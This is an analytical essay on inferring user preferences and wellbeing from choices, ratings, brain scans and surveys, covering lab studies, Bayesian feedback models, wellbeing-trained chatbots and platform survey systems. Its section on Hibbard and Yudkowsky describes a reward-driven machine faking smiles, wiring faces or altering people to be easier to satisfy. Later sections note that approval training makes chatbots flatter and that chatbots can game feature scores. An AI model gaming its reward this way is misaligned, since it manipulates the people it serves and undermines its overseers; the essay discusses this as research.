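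The researchers then tried to predict purchases at 25 cents as if they had seen real purchases only at 75 cents. The actual purchase rate rose from 20.26% at 75 cents to 27.76% at 25 cents, an increase of 7.50 percentage points. Their preferred simple model, which used people's hypothetical purchases and their guesses about others, predicted 7.66 points. In the other direction, from 25 cents to 75, the model understated the average change by 2.5%.

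The answers were much less useful when the researchers took them at face value. People said they would buy 30.88% of the time, but people making real choices bought 24.01% of the time. The price cut also had nearly twice as much effect on hypothetical purchases as on real ones. Assuming that price made no difference would have produced smaller errors overall than taking the answers at face value. The simple model worked because the relation between what people said and what they did was almost the same at both prices, so the researchers could measure the exaggeration at one price and correct for it at the other.

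An accurate average can hide errors about particular snacks. The simple model was noticeably worse at predicting which snacks would gain the most buyers. Larger models that used more kinds of answers did better, but one of them understated the average effect of the price cut by 15%. Ratings without any hypothetical purchases predicted less well. Adding people's answers improved the predictions even when the researchers also used real data on how other snacks sold at both prices, so the answers were not just a substitute for missing data.

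All of these predictions were about groups, where individual quirks tend to average out, but a recommender has to serve individuals. Bernheim and colleagues also had different people answer the questions and make the purchases, because answering a question can influence a later choice. A platform that surveys its own users cannot separate the two so easily. A follow-up paper, *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations* (Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues, 2021), develops methods that allow the gap between what people say and what they do to vary with the conditions, which matters if the exaggeration is less stable outside the laboratory. It reuses the snack data and adds a field application.

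### Predicting choices from brain scans

Bernheim, who had asked neuroeconomists to be more specific, later joined Camerer and others in trying to do that. For *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2013), Smith, Bernheim and colleagues recruited 35 people at Caltech and excluded eight who moved their heads too much in the scanner. The other 27 looked at pictures of 100 snacks, three times each, while the scanner recorded activity throughout their brains. They knew that they would have to eat some of one snack at the end, but not that they would be choosing between snacks. After the scan, the researchers showed them 50 pairs of snacks and asked them to pick one from each.

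For each person, the researchers left out two pairs at a time, fitted a model to the other 48, and used it to predict the choice in each omitted pair. The predictions were significantly better than chance for just over half of the participants, and 68.2% of the predictions for this group were correct. When the predicted probability of a pick rose by 10 percentage points, the actual frequency rose by about 8. For the other participants, fewer than 60% of predictions were correct, which was not significantly better than chance.

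The 68.2% figure covers only the people for whom the method worked, so we should expect a lower figure for a new person. The researchers did better when they averaged brain responses across the group to predict how much the group valued new snacks, and had moderate success when they applied one group's model to another group. They did not test whether the scans added anything to a simple rating. That comparison matters in practice because a rating costs almost nothing, while each participant received $100 to lie in a scanner.

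Both experiments tested how well the signals matched real choices. They are therefore good evidence that answers, and to a lesser extent brain activity, can stand in for unobserved choices, but weaker evidence that the signals can correct people's bad choices. A decoder trained to predict midnight scrolling could at best reproduce the scrolling, including whatever was mistaken about it.

### Feedback as a noisy pick

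Robot designers also have to combine several kinds of evidence about what people want. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a common method, which treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of things the person could have done and assumes that people tend to choose what leads to better results. The designer has to specify the options and work out what each one implies for the robot's behaviour, which the paper calls grounding. For example, a person can hit the off switch, which means that the robot stays where it is, or leave it alone, which means that the robot carries on with its plan. If the person hits it, the robot can infer that they probably prefer stopping to the plan, and avoid similar plans later.

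If r(c) is the value of the behaviour that option c leads to, the probability of picking c is

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options. With two options, this is the logistic model with a rationality parameter. Each kind of feedback can have its own β, so a learner can treat a considered rating as less noisy than a swipe. Comparisons are the simplest case, and they became the standard feedback for training chatbots.

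How a signal should be interpreted depends on the options the person was comparing. People tend to praise or scold a robot according to whether it did better than they expected, so Jeon and colleagues interpret a scolding as a preference for the expected performance over the actual one. Similarly, a viewer who expected a masterpiece may give a decent film a low rating. The designer usually has to guess which options the person had in mind, and a wrong guess can lead to wrong inferences about what the person values.

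Brain responses do not fit this recipe well, because people do not choose an error-related potential from a set of options. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe will not suit every kind of feedback. A designer can still build an observation model for a brain response by measuring how often it follows events that people dislike, but cannot justify the model by assuming that people choose the response that serves them best.

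Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues think an algorithm should infer the mental states behind a person's behaviour, not merely predict what the person will do next. They call this the inversion problem because the algorithm has to reason backwards from behaviour to its causes.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to expect clicks to mislead in a consistent direction. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and more predictable than considered judgements, so a system built to predict accurately will learn the reactions best. Lerman recommends asking people about their longer-term preferences through surveys and prompts. The paper sets out a framework and does not measure the size of the bias. But if Lerman is right, lowering β for clicks would not be enough, because β allows only for random error.

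### When a pick and a rating disagree

Suppose a learner has to work out which of two feeds, A and B, a user would prefer on reflection. It starts by giving each feed a probability of 0.5. The user picks A, and such picks are right 70% of the time, so the probability for A rises to 0.7. After trying both, the user rates A below B.

If ratings are right 80% of the time, users who are really better off with A would rate it as worse 20% of the time, and users who are better off with B would do so 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the new probability for A is

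(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

and the learner should switch to B. If ratings are right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.28 / 0.46, or about 0.61, and the learner should stay with A. The tipping point is 70%, where the rating exactly cancels the pick.

The user did the same things in both cases, but the learner's decision depends on a number it cannot get from the record of picks. The 70% accuracy for picks is also an assumption. Setting it at 100% amounts to relying on choices alone, because no rating with an accuracy below 100% could then change the result.

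A signal's accuracy also depends on how much the options differ in value. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, a rating with a β of 1 is right 80% of the time if the two feeds differ in value by about 1.39, but only 60% of the time if they differ by about 0.41. Designers who measured accuracy on easy comparisons would therefore trust ratings too much on close ones. Response times may help identify close comparisons, since people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option.

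### Errors with a common cause

If the user picks A on three evenings, and the errors are independent, the probability for A reaches 0.93. An 80% accurate rating against A then lowers it only to 0.76. But if the user opens A every evening out of habit, the second and third picks add no information, and the probability after the rating is still 0.37. A click log may contain thousands of picks, so a learner that treats them as independent will hardly respond to a complaint.

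Jeon and colleagues combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, which they say requires the signals to be independent given the person's values. They also warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may end up with worse goals than a designer would have written by hand.

A pick and a rating can also both be wrong for the same reason, such as a bad mood or an attractive thumbnail. The table shows 100 cases in which picks are right 70 times and ratings 80 times. In the last column, the errors coincide more often than they would by chance. The probabilities assume that A and B are equally likely to be better before the pick and rating are considered, and that errors are equally common whichever is better.

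| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
| Only the pick right | 14 | 5 |
| Only the rating right | 24 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 15 |
| Probability for A if the user picks A and rates it better | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Probability for A if the user picks A and rates it worse | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Shared errors make agreement between the pick and the rating weaker evidence that both are right. In this example, they also make disagreement stronger evidence that the pick is wrong. With shared errors, the two disagree in only 20 cases, and the rating is right in 15 of them. If ratings were right only 60% of the time, shared errors would instead strengthen the case for the pick when the two disagree. A learner that wrongly assumes the errors are independent will be too confident when the signals agree and not confident enough when they differ.

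### Where the accuracy figure could come from

Designers could start by asking people to rate the same feeds in two different weeks. If the ratings change although nothing else has, they must contain noise. But this test cannot detect a mistake that someone makes every time.

The rate at which picks and ratings agree does not show which is more accurate either. If picks are right 70% of the time, ratings are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree 62% of the time. They would agree just as often if the two accuracies were swapped. A third signal could show which is more accurate, because the three pairwise rates of agreement are enough to calculate all three accuracies. This calculation assumes that all the errors are independent and that the signals are right more often than wrong. The second assumption is needed because signals that were wrong as often as these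 are right would produce the same rates of agreement, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed goals predict the same behaviour.

A more promising approach is to find circumstances in which people choose well and check the ratings there. Köszegi and Rabin say that a theory of mistakes will often need assumptions about when people do not make them. They think it reasonable to assume, for example, that hungry people know what food is worth to them at that moment. Designers could similarly compare ratings with the choices people make when they are rested and know both options, then apply the resulting estimate of the ratings' accuracy to other circumstances. The snack experiment gives this some support, because a relation the researchers measured at one price held at another. Applying an estimate from calm afternoons to midnight is a bigger step, and the designers cannot check it against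 midnight choices, because those choices are in doubt.

We might also use people's experience to decide which of their choices to trust. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) assumes that mistakes disappear once people have experienced the options, and uses observed choices to identify the preferences that matter for welfare. That assumption seems reasonable for someone trying two unfamiliar feeds, but less plausible for people who have spent hundreds of evenings on the same app and still misjudge when they will stop.

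When people's responses conflict, designers could also let them decide which one was the mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave participants an incentive to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke those rules. Many revised their choices to fit the rules. A platform could likewise show users that they keep picking a feed they rate badly, and ask whether it should go by their choices or their ratings. Their answer could also be wrong, and some people may change a choice just to look consistent. But the answer comes from the person whose preferences are at issue, and it addresses the conflict directly.

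If the designers remain unsure, the learner can include that uncertainty in its calculations. If it assigns equal probability to ratings being 80% or 60% accurate, it should treat this one rating as 70% accurate, which returns the probability for A to 0.5. It then has more reason to ask the user another question than to switch feeds. Jeon and colleagues propose that the learner request the kind of feedback it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, while allowing for the person's time. In their simulations, demonstrations were the best feedback to request early on, and comparisons were better for the later details. However, this rule relies on the same observation models, so a learner that overestimates the accuracy of ratings will also ask for too many of them.

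## The case for making wellbeing itself the target

Even a system that knew exactly what someone wanted on reflection might not make that person's life go well. Supporters of the third position therefore want systems to aim at wellbeing itself and treat choices and ratings as imperfect evidence of it. A system could still use Bayes' rule to combine a choice with a rating, but "A is better" would mean that the user's life goes better with A, even if the user would prefer B.

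Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, retell two philosophers' examples in which getting what you want differs from faring well. Derek Parfit imagined a cheap pill that is highly addictive and brings no pleasure. A system that counted satisfied desires would have a reason to get people addicted, because it could then satisfy a strong new desire every day. Supporters of the middle position have a good answer, since hardly anyone would want, on reflection, to be addicted. John Rawls's example is harder for them. He imagined a man whose main aim in life is to count the blades of grass in a lawn. The man is not misinformed, and the counting does not make him happy. The middle position implies that a system should help him count, while a hedonist would doubt that the help does him any good.

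The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the term "experienced utility" for how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is as a person lives it, as opposed to the weight it gets in a decision. In a passage of his 2002 Nobel lecture that Mazeika and colleagues quote, he argued that theories of choice that ignore feelings such as regret lead to advice that does not maximise experienced utility. The viewer's swipes are evidence of how much weight the next video had in each decision, but not of how the two hours felt.

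### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that developers reward machines directly for human happiness. He wanted to protect people from machines far more intelligent than they are. He distrusted fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because a super-intelligent machine could look for loopholes.

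In Hibbard's plan, developers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned permanently into more powerful machines, as the source of their rewards and penalties. Engineers would now call the simpler machines reward models. Hibbard also suggested rewarding predicted future happiness, and measures such as health and wealth. He warned against using only average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

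Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected on a mailing list in 2003 that such a machine would produce the expressions without the happiness. He argued that it could meet its goal with a euphoric drug or with quintillions of tiny mannequins, and that it would appear to work until it was powerful enough to replace people. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine would predict the long-term effects of its actions and would learn that happiness goes with friends, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

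Three years later, Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether the machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

Yudkowsky answered in the essay *Magical Categories* (2008) that it is easy to tell two things apart but hard to get a machine to classify them as we would. Suppose a machine is trained on three smiles, labelled happy, and some frowns, cats and boats, labelled not happy. A rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits these examples as well as one that excludes them. He also told a story, which he could not trace to a source, about an army project to train a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. The network passed a test on new photographs but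 failed in the army's own trials, because the original tank pictures were all taken on cloudy days and it had learned to recognise the weather.

In a June 2006 email, Hibbard argued that people broadly agree on what a human is, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with them will learn to classify as they do. By then he had given up the permanent recogniser. In a 2004 revision, which Hibbard quotes in an earlier email, the machine keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and people's agreement reinforces what it learns. Yudkowsky thought such a machine could manufacture things that resemble people agreeing.

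Yudkowsky's essay also contains an objection that does not depend on misclassification. A machine with a perfect detector of human smiles could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard (2012) later admitted in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that he had made a related mistake, because the machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument but now considered it moot.

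Later AI's ability to classify outcomes has turned out closer to what Hibbard expected. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could tell good outcomes from bad ones in text nearly as well as an average person. Yudkowsky and his colleagues reply that they always expected advanced machines to understand human values, and that the hard part is making a machine care about them. Barnett thinks they had also expected specifying those values in a usable form to be hard. Either way, good judgement about ordinary cases does not guarantee good judgement about the strange ones a powerful system might create in pursuit of a high score.

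Yudkowsky's other objection still stands, because a machine can make people easier to satisfy and still be right about how satisfied they are. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines an agent's goal in terms of the state of the world, as the agent models it, so the agent gains nothing by deceiving its own senses. This removes the incentive to show its camera fake smiles, but not the incentive to alter people so that they are easier to satisfy.

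The exchange does not show that choices would be a safer target. If developers rewarded a powerful machine for giving people what they choose, it would have a similar incentive to change them so that they choose whatever is easiest to supply. Both targets become dangerous when a system can change the people whose responses determine its reward.

### Predicting how a video feels

By 2022, researchers could test something like Hibbard's first step on ordinary videos. Mazeika and colleagues worried that platforms maximise watch time while their users are unhappy, and wanted models to predict how a video would make people feel. They collected clips from Reddit and Instagram, averaging about 14 seconds, and removed the sound so that the labels would reflect what happens in each clip rather than the soundtrack.

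Their first dataset, Video Cognitive Empathy, contains 61,046 clips. An average of 13 paid online workers watched each clip, marked which of 27 emotions it made them feel, and rated each emotion's strength from 1 to 10. The researchers kept the whole spread of answers because people react differently to the same clip.

The second dataset, Video to Valence, covers 26,670 of those clips and records which of two clips is more pleasant. The researchers asked workers which clip *other* workers would find more pleasant, and told them to use their own view if unsure. The labels are therefore partly guesses about other people's feelings. Nine workers judged each pair, unless early answers showed a lot of disagreement, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least eight agreed. They then trained video models to score clips with the logistic formula that developers use for chatbot answers.

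| What the model had to predict | Best video model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three strongest emotions people reported | 68.9% | 11.1% |
| The more pleasant of two clips | 86.7% | 50% |
| The full order of three or four clips | 44.6% | 17% |

Always answering "amusement" would have scored 35.7% on the emotion task, so the first result is less impressive than a comparison with random guessing suggests. The 86.7% applies only to pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, but a recommender also has to handle clips that divide people. The best models also relied on earlier training to recognise human actions. Without that training, the same model judged only 63.4% of the pairs correctly.

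The researchers also tried to predict pleasantness from the emotions people had reported. Predictions from joy alone were 51% accurate, barely better than chance, while predictions from all 27 emotions were 89.6% accurate. The researchers had limited the number of easy pairs, such as a joyful clip and a frightening one, which probably made joy a weaker predictor. Still, a sensor that detected only joy would have missed most of what made one clip more pleasant than another.

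Mazeika and colleagues use the datasets to support a broader argument that preferences, choices and wellbeing are different things. Preferences are what people want, choices are what they do, and wellbeing is how they fare as a result. Their main evidence is that Americans have not become happier since 1970, although output per person has more than tripled after inflation. This is weak evidence about preferences, because much else changed over those fifty years, and people may have come to expect more before calling themselves happy.

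The clips cannot test the argument either, because the workers did not choose what to watch and nobody asked them later whether they were glad to have seen it. A viewer can enjoy a prank video for 14 seconds and still regret the evening they spent watching videos. The datasets measure momentary pleasantness, which amounts to welfare only if something like hedonism is true.

Mazeika and colleagues advised against using the labels in products because the labels came from about 400 workers, mostly in the United States. They also warned that predictions of emotion could make addictive recommendations and persuasive media more effective. Supporters of recent proposals for chatbots draw the same distinction between what people want and how they fare, but they want to measure what happens to users over weeks, not how a clip makes them feel.

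### Judging a chatbot by what happens later

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that every chatbot provider should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term wellbeing. They accept that immediate preferences are a reasonable target for tasks such as coding and summarising. They are concerned with advice about relationships, habits and hard decisions, where the answer people want to hear is often not the one that helps them, and training on approval encourages flattery.

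They would judge a conversation's effect on wellbeing by what follows over days, weeks or longer, such as less regret, steady progress towards a goal, better relationships or more accurate beliefs, rather than by how good the user feels at the time. An athlete, for example, can be in pain during a session and proud of it afterwards. Users who agreed would answer follow-up questions, and researchers could also evaluate the mode across a whole study with established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Users would choose between a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them and a "coach" that challenges them, and they could always overrule it.

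Delayed outcomes are hard to train on because it is hard to tell which actions contributed to them. This is known as the credit-assignment problem. Suppose someone discusses leaving a job with a chatbot, gets thirty replies, and reports some regret six weeks later. Developers can't tell from the report which replies helped, or whether an unpleasant new boss mattered more than all of them. Anderson and colleagues think this problem pushes developers towards plentiful, immediate signals, such as engagement.

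It is much easier for developers to tell which of two versions of a chatbot is better than to tell which of its habits makes it better. Suppose people rate their regret from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and one habit, such as reassuring people too quickly, raises the average by 0.05 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need follow-ups from about 14,000 people who talked to a version with the habit and another 14,000 who talked to one without it. If two versions differed by 0.5 points overall, about 140 people for each would be enough.

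### Three ways to train on delayed outcomes

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, which differ in cost. Their example is a user who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once. If the chatbot repeats it for weeks, the user may put off looking honestly at the situation, though someone judging each reply separately would see nothing wrong.

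The easiest option is to score each reply for features that psychologists have linked to wellbeing. For example, a reply might help the user live with uncertainty, invite them to consider the other person's view, or offer sympathy without endorsing their interpretation. A developer could score these features immediately instead of waiting weeks. But someone still has to check that the features lead to better outcomes when the replies come from a chatbot. A chatbot could learn to ask "How might they see it?" in every reply and score well without helping anyone.

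The next option is a value model, which predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. The developer can then credit each reply with the change in the prediction. Suppose the user will later rate how much clarity they gained on a scale of 1 to 7. The value model predicts 4.0 at the start, 3.6 after a soothing reply, and 4.5 after a reply that asks what the other person has actually done. The soothing reply gets −0.4 and the question gets +0.9. If the user's eventual rating is 5, the developer adds a final +0.5.

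These credits add up to 1.0, the eventual rating minus the first prediction. The chatbot cannot influence the first prediction, so it can raise the total only by raising the eventual rating. Wrong later predictions may credit the wrong replies and slow training, but they do not change which behaviour earns the most credit overall. This is the appeal of potential-based shaping, a 1999 technique that Anderson and colleagues suggest. They note that it does not help developers decide which outcome to aim for.

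The guarantee also requires real ratings at the end. Many users will probably ignore the follow-up, and a developer might replace the missing ratings with the value model's last prediction. The chatbot could then earn credit for conversations only because the value model predicted high ratings.

The most expensive method is to compare whole conversations and train the chatbot to favour the kind that ends in less regret or greater clarity. A developer could use the logistic formula for this too, with each conversation as an option. This avoids dividing the credit between replies, but the developer has to collect outcomes over weeks or months. The conversations being compared also usually involve different people with different problems. Users whose feelings turn out to be returned will probably report less regret whatever the chatbot told them. Randomly assigning users to versions of the chatbot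 would remove this bias on average, although any single comparison would still be noisy.

Anderson and colleagues propose combining such signals with separate targets for helpfulness, truthfulness and users' control over their own decisions, and setting explicit limits on failures such as manipulation. They did not train a model this way for the paper. Their evidence mostly concerns the faults of existing chatbots. It includes a 2025 study by Lennart Luettgau and others in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but their wellbeing did not improve. These findings are a good reason to measure delayed outcomes, but they do not show that training on them would work.

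Other researchers have made similar proposals. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) also criticises training on immediate satisfaction, and considers possible long-term harm to people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) recommends tracking changes in users, such as a loss of cognitive skills, and using the results as rewards or as limits that training must meet. A limit may be the safer way to use a rough measure, because a chatbot that already meets the limit gets no extra reward for pushing the measure further.

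### Who decides what counts as flourishing?

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want developers to support human flourishing at every stage, from the text a model first learns from to its memory of a user's goals, rather than only in a single optional mode. The group includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They discuss theories of welfare based on pleasure, desire, objective goods and virtue, but don't choose between them. They would let users and communities decide for themselves what flourishing means.

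This is easier to arrange for an optional mode than for a whole model. Laukkonen and colleagues, for example, would give extra weight to considerate and cooperative writing in the data for the first stage of training. Users couldn't switch off the effects of that data the way they can switch off a coach. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore want base models that draw on many cultures and that communities can adapt, though someone still has to select the text before those communities have a say.

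They also recognise that long-term data are hard to collect, and look for early signs that could be used instead. These signs concern the user, whereas Anderson and colleagues' cheapest option scores the chatbot's replies. One sign is whether people feel more capable, more in control and closer to others after using the system. Another is whether the system helps them finish a task while they learn to do it alone. A developer could check the second sign by withdrawing the help and seeing how people manage. Their performance without help is probably harder to fake than a pleasant feeling.

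Both groups tie wellbeing closely to what users say they want. Anderson and colleagues would have the chatbot justify its challenges by the user's stated goals or by evidence, and Laukkonen and colleagues would have it resist short-term preferences that conflict with the user's stated long-term goals. Someone who wants learners to serve considered preferences could accept much of this. But serving considered preferences conflicts with targeting wellbeing when someone, like the man who counts grass, reflects carefully and still wants something that makes his follow-up answers worse. Unlike Hibbard's machine, Anderson and colleagues' coach would let him overrule it, so it would pursue his wellbeing only as long as he allowed it to.

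### Is ordinary preference training the better default?

One objection is that training on immediate preferences is still the best default, because it produces chatbots that most people find useful and pleasant. A chatbot that pursued people's long-term wellbeing might seem intrusive or preachy, the objection goes, and they might stop using it. Anderson and colleagues reply that they would keep the default and only add a mode that people can choose for personal advice.

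This reply largely meets the objection, but it limits what the proposal can achieve. People who know they tend to seek reassurance may switch on the coach, but those who think they are just asking a friend's opinion probably won't, like the viewers who never set a time limit. Asking users to pick a mode when they first seek personal advice might reach more of them, though it would cause some annoyance.

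Another objection is that providers could get the same result without new training by changing the product around the model, such as by adding a menu of roles or instructing the model to challenge people more. Anderson and colleagues think such measures help, but expect a model trained for approval to keep drifting back towards agreement. Developers could test this by randomly assigning users to an ordinary chatbot or one trained on delayed outcomes, giving both chatbots the same coaching instructions, and asking both groups of users the same questions six weeks later.

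## What survey answers add to records of behaviour

The large video platforms already ask people how they feel straight after a video, which is easier and faster than asking six weeks later. They also know what the same people watched, liked and skipped, so they can measure how much the answers add to this record. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Five of the seven were already using surveys about individual posts in their rankings, although most large platforms still ranked mainly by predicted engagement.

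### What the same behaviour means

In January 2026, Meta described a survey on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Each day it picks some viewing sessions at random and asks one question about a video the person has just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta reduces the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them, using inputs that include the main ranking system's predictions of what the viewer will do. Because most of the inputs come from behaviour, the model can score videos for people who have never answered a survey.

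Meta compared the model with an older rule that guessed people's interests from their engagement. Precision, the share of videos flagged as a match that people said did match, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of matching videos that were flagged, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

These figures imply that people called about 39 videos in 100 a match. The old rule flagged 37, 18 of them correctly, while the new model flagged 41, 26 of them correctly. The old rule was a weak baseline, since always guessing "no match" would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rule.

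Some of the improvement therefore comes from replacing a crude rule with a trained model. But Meta could not have trained a model of stated interest without the survey answers. The behavioural data already contained clues to what people would say, and the survey helped Meta build an observation model by letting it estimate how behaviour relates to stated interest instead of assuming the relationship.

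Meta then tested the new score on more than 10 million users, modestly boosting videos with high scores and demoting those with low scores. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports that more people kept using the app, but gives no figure.

### Which answers predict a return

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another group at Meta, looked for the survey question that best predicts whether people will come back. They ran three surveys in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. One asked how likely people were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The other two asked whether the video was worth their time and whether it matched their interests. The surveys appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped.

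The researchers first used 28 days of history, that day's activity, reactions to the video, its topic, and facts such as the person's age group to predict who would return the next day. They then added the answer to one question at a time.

| Answer added | Number of answers | Accuracy, everyone | Accuracy, people with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for similar posts | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
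| Worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |

The answer about returning reduced wrong predictions from 22 in 100 to 17. The other two made no significant difference.

The answer about returning also had little mutual information with likes, comments, watch time or any other engagement signal, with all values below 0.15. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The values would be low if the answers added useful new information, but also if people ticked boxes at random. Rare actions such as comments keep the values low too, because there is little uncertainty about something that almost never happens. The fact that the answers predicted next-day returns is therefore much better evidence that they are meaningful.

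By that test, the "worth your time" and interest answers look uninformative. Perhaps people answer too casually to add anything to what a platform already knows about their behaviour. The workshop participants similarly considered "worth your time" a low bar, and it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

But the answers may contain information about something other than returning. The viewer who called two hours of videos a waste of time may well open the app again the next night, and knowing about the complaint would not help predict that. The "worth your time" answers also do not look like pure noise. When the researchers averaged each person's answers within a type of content, the averages for "worth your time" and for returning had a correlation of 0.63, though some of that may come from people who give high marks to everything.

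The comparison measured only next-day return, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Meta's other test used the same question, and Meta reported higher ratings and more returns, which suggests that the interest answers are useful. The two results are compatible because ranking every video by predicted answers can change the whole feed, even if one answer about one video reveals little about whether someone will return.

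We should also expect that asking people how likely they are to return helps predict whether they do. Someone can answer "very likely" because they know their habits, even if they wish those habits were different.

When Bakhshi and colleagues used predicted answers about returning to adjust the live feed for 14 days, "not interested" reports fell by 2.6%, but sessions per user rose by only 0.03%. The earlier five-point gain in accuracy came from a test that used people's actual answers, whereas the live feed relied on a model's predictions of them, based mostly on behaviour. This helps explain why the rise in sessions was so small by comparison. One platform at the workshop said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation in those answers.

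### Fewer than one answer per 10,000 views

Platforms have to guess because they collect so few answers. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, shows a survey on about 0.5% of video views, and people respond to fewer than 2% of the surveys (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). It therefore gets fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

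Someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer a survey less than once every 100 days on average. A platform with a billion views a day could still collect up to 100,000 answers a day, enough to learn what kinds of people are satisfied with what kinds of video. But it would learn very little from any one person's answers, and would have to assume that people who behave alike also feel alike. That assumption fails for two people who both watch until midnight, one happily and one with regret.

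Because survey answers are scarce, views can overwhelm them when a model learns from both. Li and colleagues' system, EASQ, therefore gives the answers a separate route through the model.

The main network turns facts about the viewer and the video into a list of numbers, and a small add-on calculates a correction to that list. Only survey answers can change the add-on, and they can't change the main network. The parts of the system that predict behaviour and satisfaction both use the list and the correction. The add-on is a form of low-rank adaptation, which needs far fewer adjustable numbers than an ordinary layer, so it can learn from fewer survey answers. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, while a rank-8 add-on for it has 8,192.

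The survey answers can affect what people see only if they influence the main network, which produces the final ranking. EASQ therefore takes pairs of videos in which one has the better survey rating, and penalises the main network if it does not favour that video strongly enough. How strongly it must do so depends on the scores from the satisfaction part, which keep changing as new answers arrive.

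Kuaishou tested EASQ for a week in two parts of its service, using 5.1% of its traffic. "Dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% in one part and 1.13% in the other, and "satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%. In both parts, watch time rose by about half a percent and the platform's seven-day measure of retention rose by about 0.04%.

At Kuaishou, as at Meta, survey ratings and engagement rose together. This suggests that the companies can make some improvements without losing engagement. But it doesn't show what a platform would do with a video that holds people's attention and leaves them dissatisfied, which is the case where survey answers could matter most.

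### Who answers the survey

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020) found in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* that ratings in a large recommender were higher where response rates were higher. If satisfied people answer more often, a platform that averages the answers will overestimate its users' satisfaction, an error survey researchers call nonresponse bias.

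Suppose a platform shows a survey to 10,000 regular viewers and 10,000 occasional ones. Regular viewers are happier with the videos and more willing to answer.

| | Regular viewers | Occasional viewers | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, out of 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| Number who answer | 400 | 100 | |
| Number who answer "satisfied" | 320 | 40 | 72% |
| Weight for each answer | 25 | 100 | |
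| Weighted "satisfied" answers | 8,000 | 4,000 | 60% |

Among viewers who answer, 72% are satisfied, but the true figure for all viewers is 60%. To correct this, the platform weights each answer by 1 divided by that viewer's probability of answering. A regular viewer has a 4% chance of answering, so each answer stands for 25 people. An occasional viewer has a 1% chance, so each answer stands for 100. The weighted total gives the right figure, but it is less precise because the 100 answers from occasional viewers now count for half the total. The 500 weighted answers are about as reliable as 320 unweighted ones.

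Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) used this method at TikTok in *USM*. They trained one model to predict whether a person would submit a survey, then used its predictions to weight the answers when training a second model to predict them. The score for predicting satisfaction answers rose from 0.742 to 0.766, where 0.5 is again chance. Among the quarter of users least likely to respond, it rose from 0.71 to 0.855. Traverse and colleagues also found smaller errors for groups with low response rates, and higher satisfaction in a live test.

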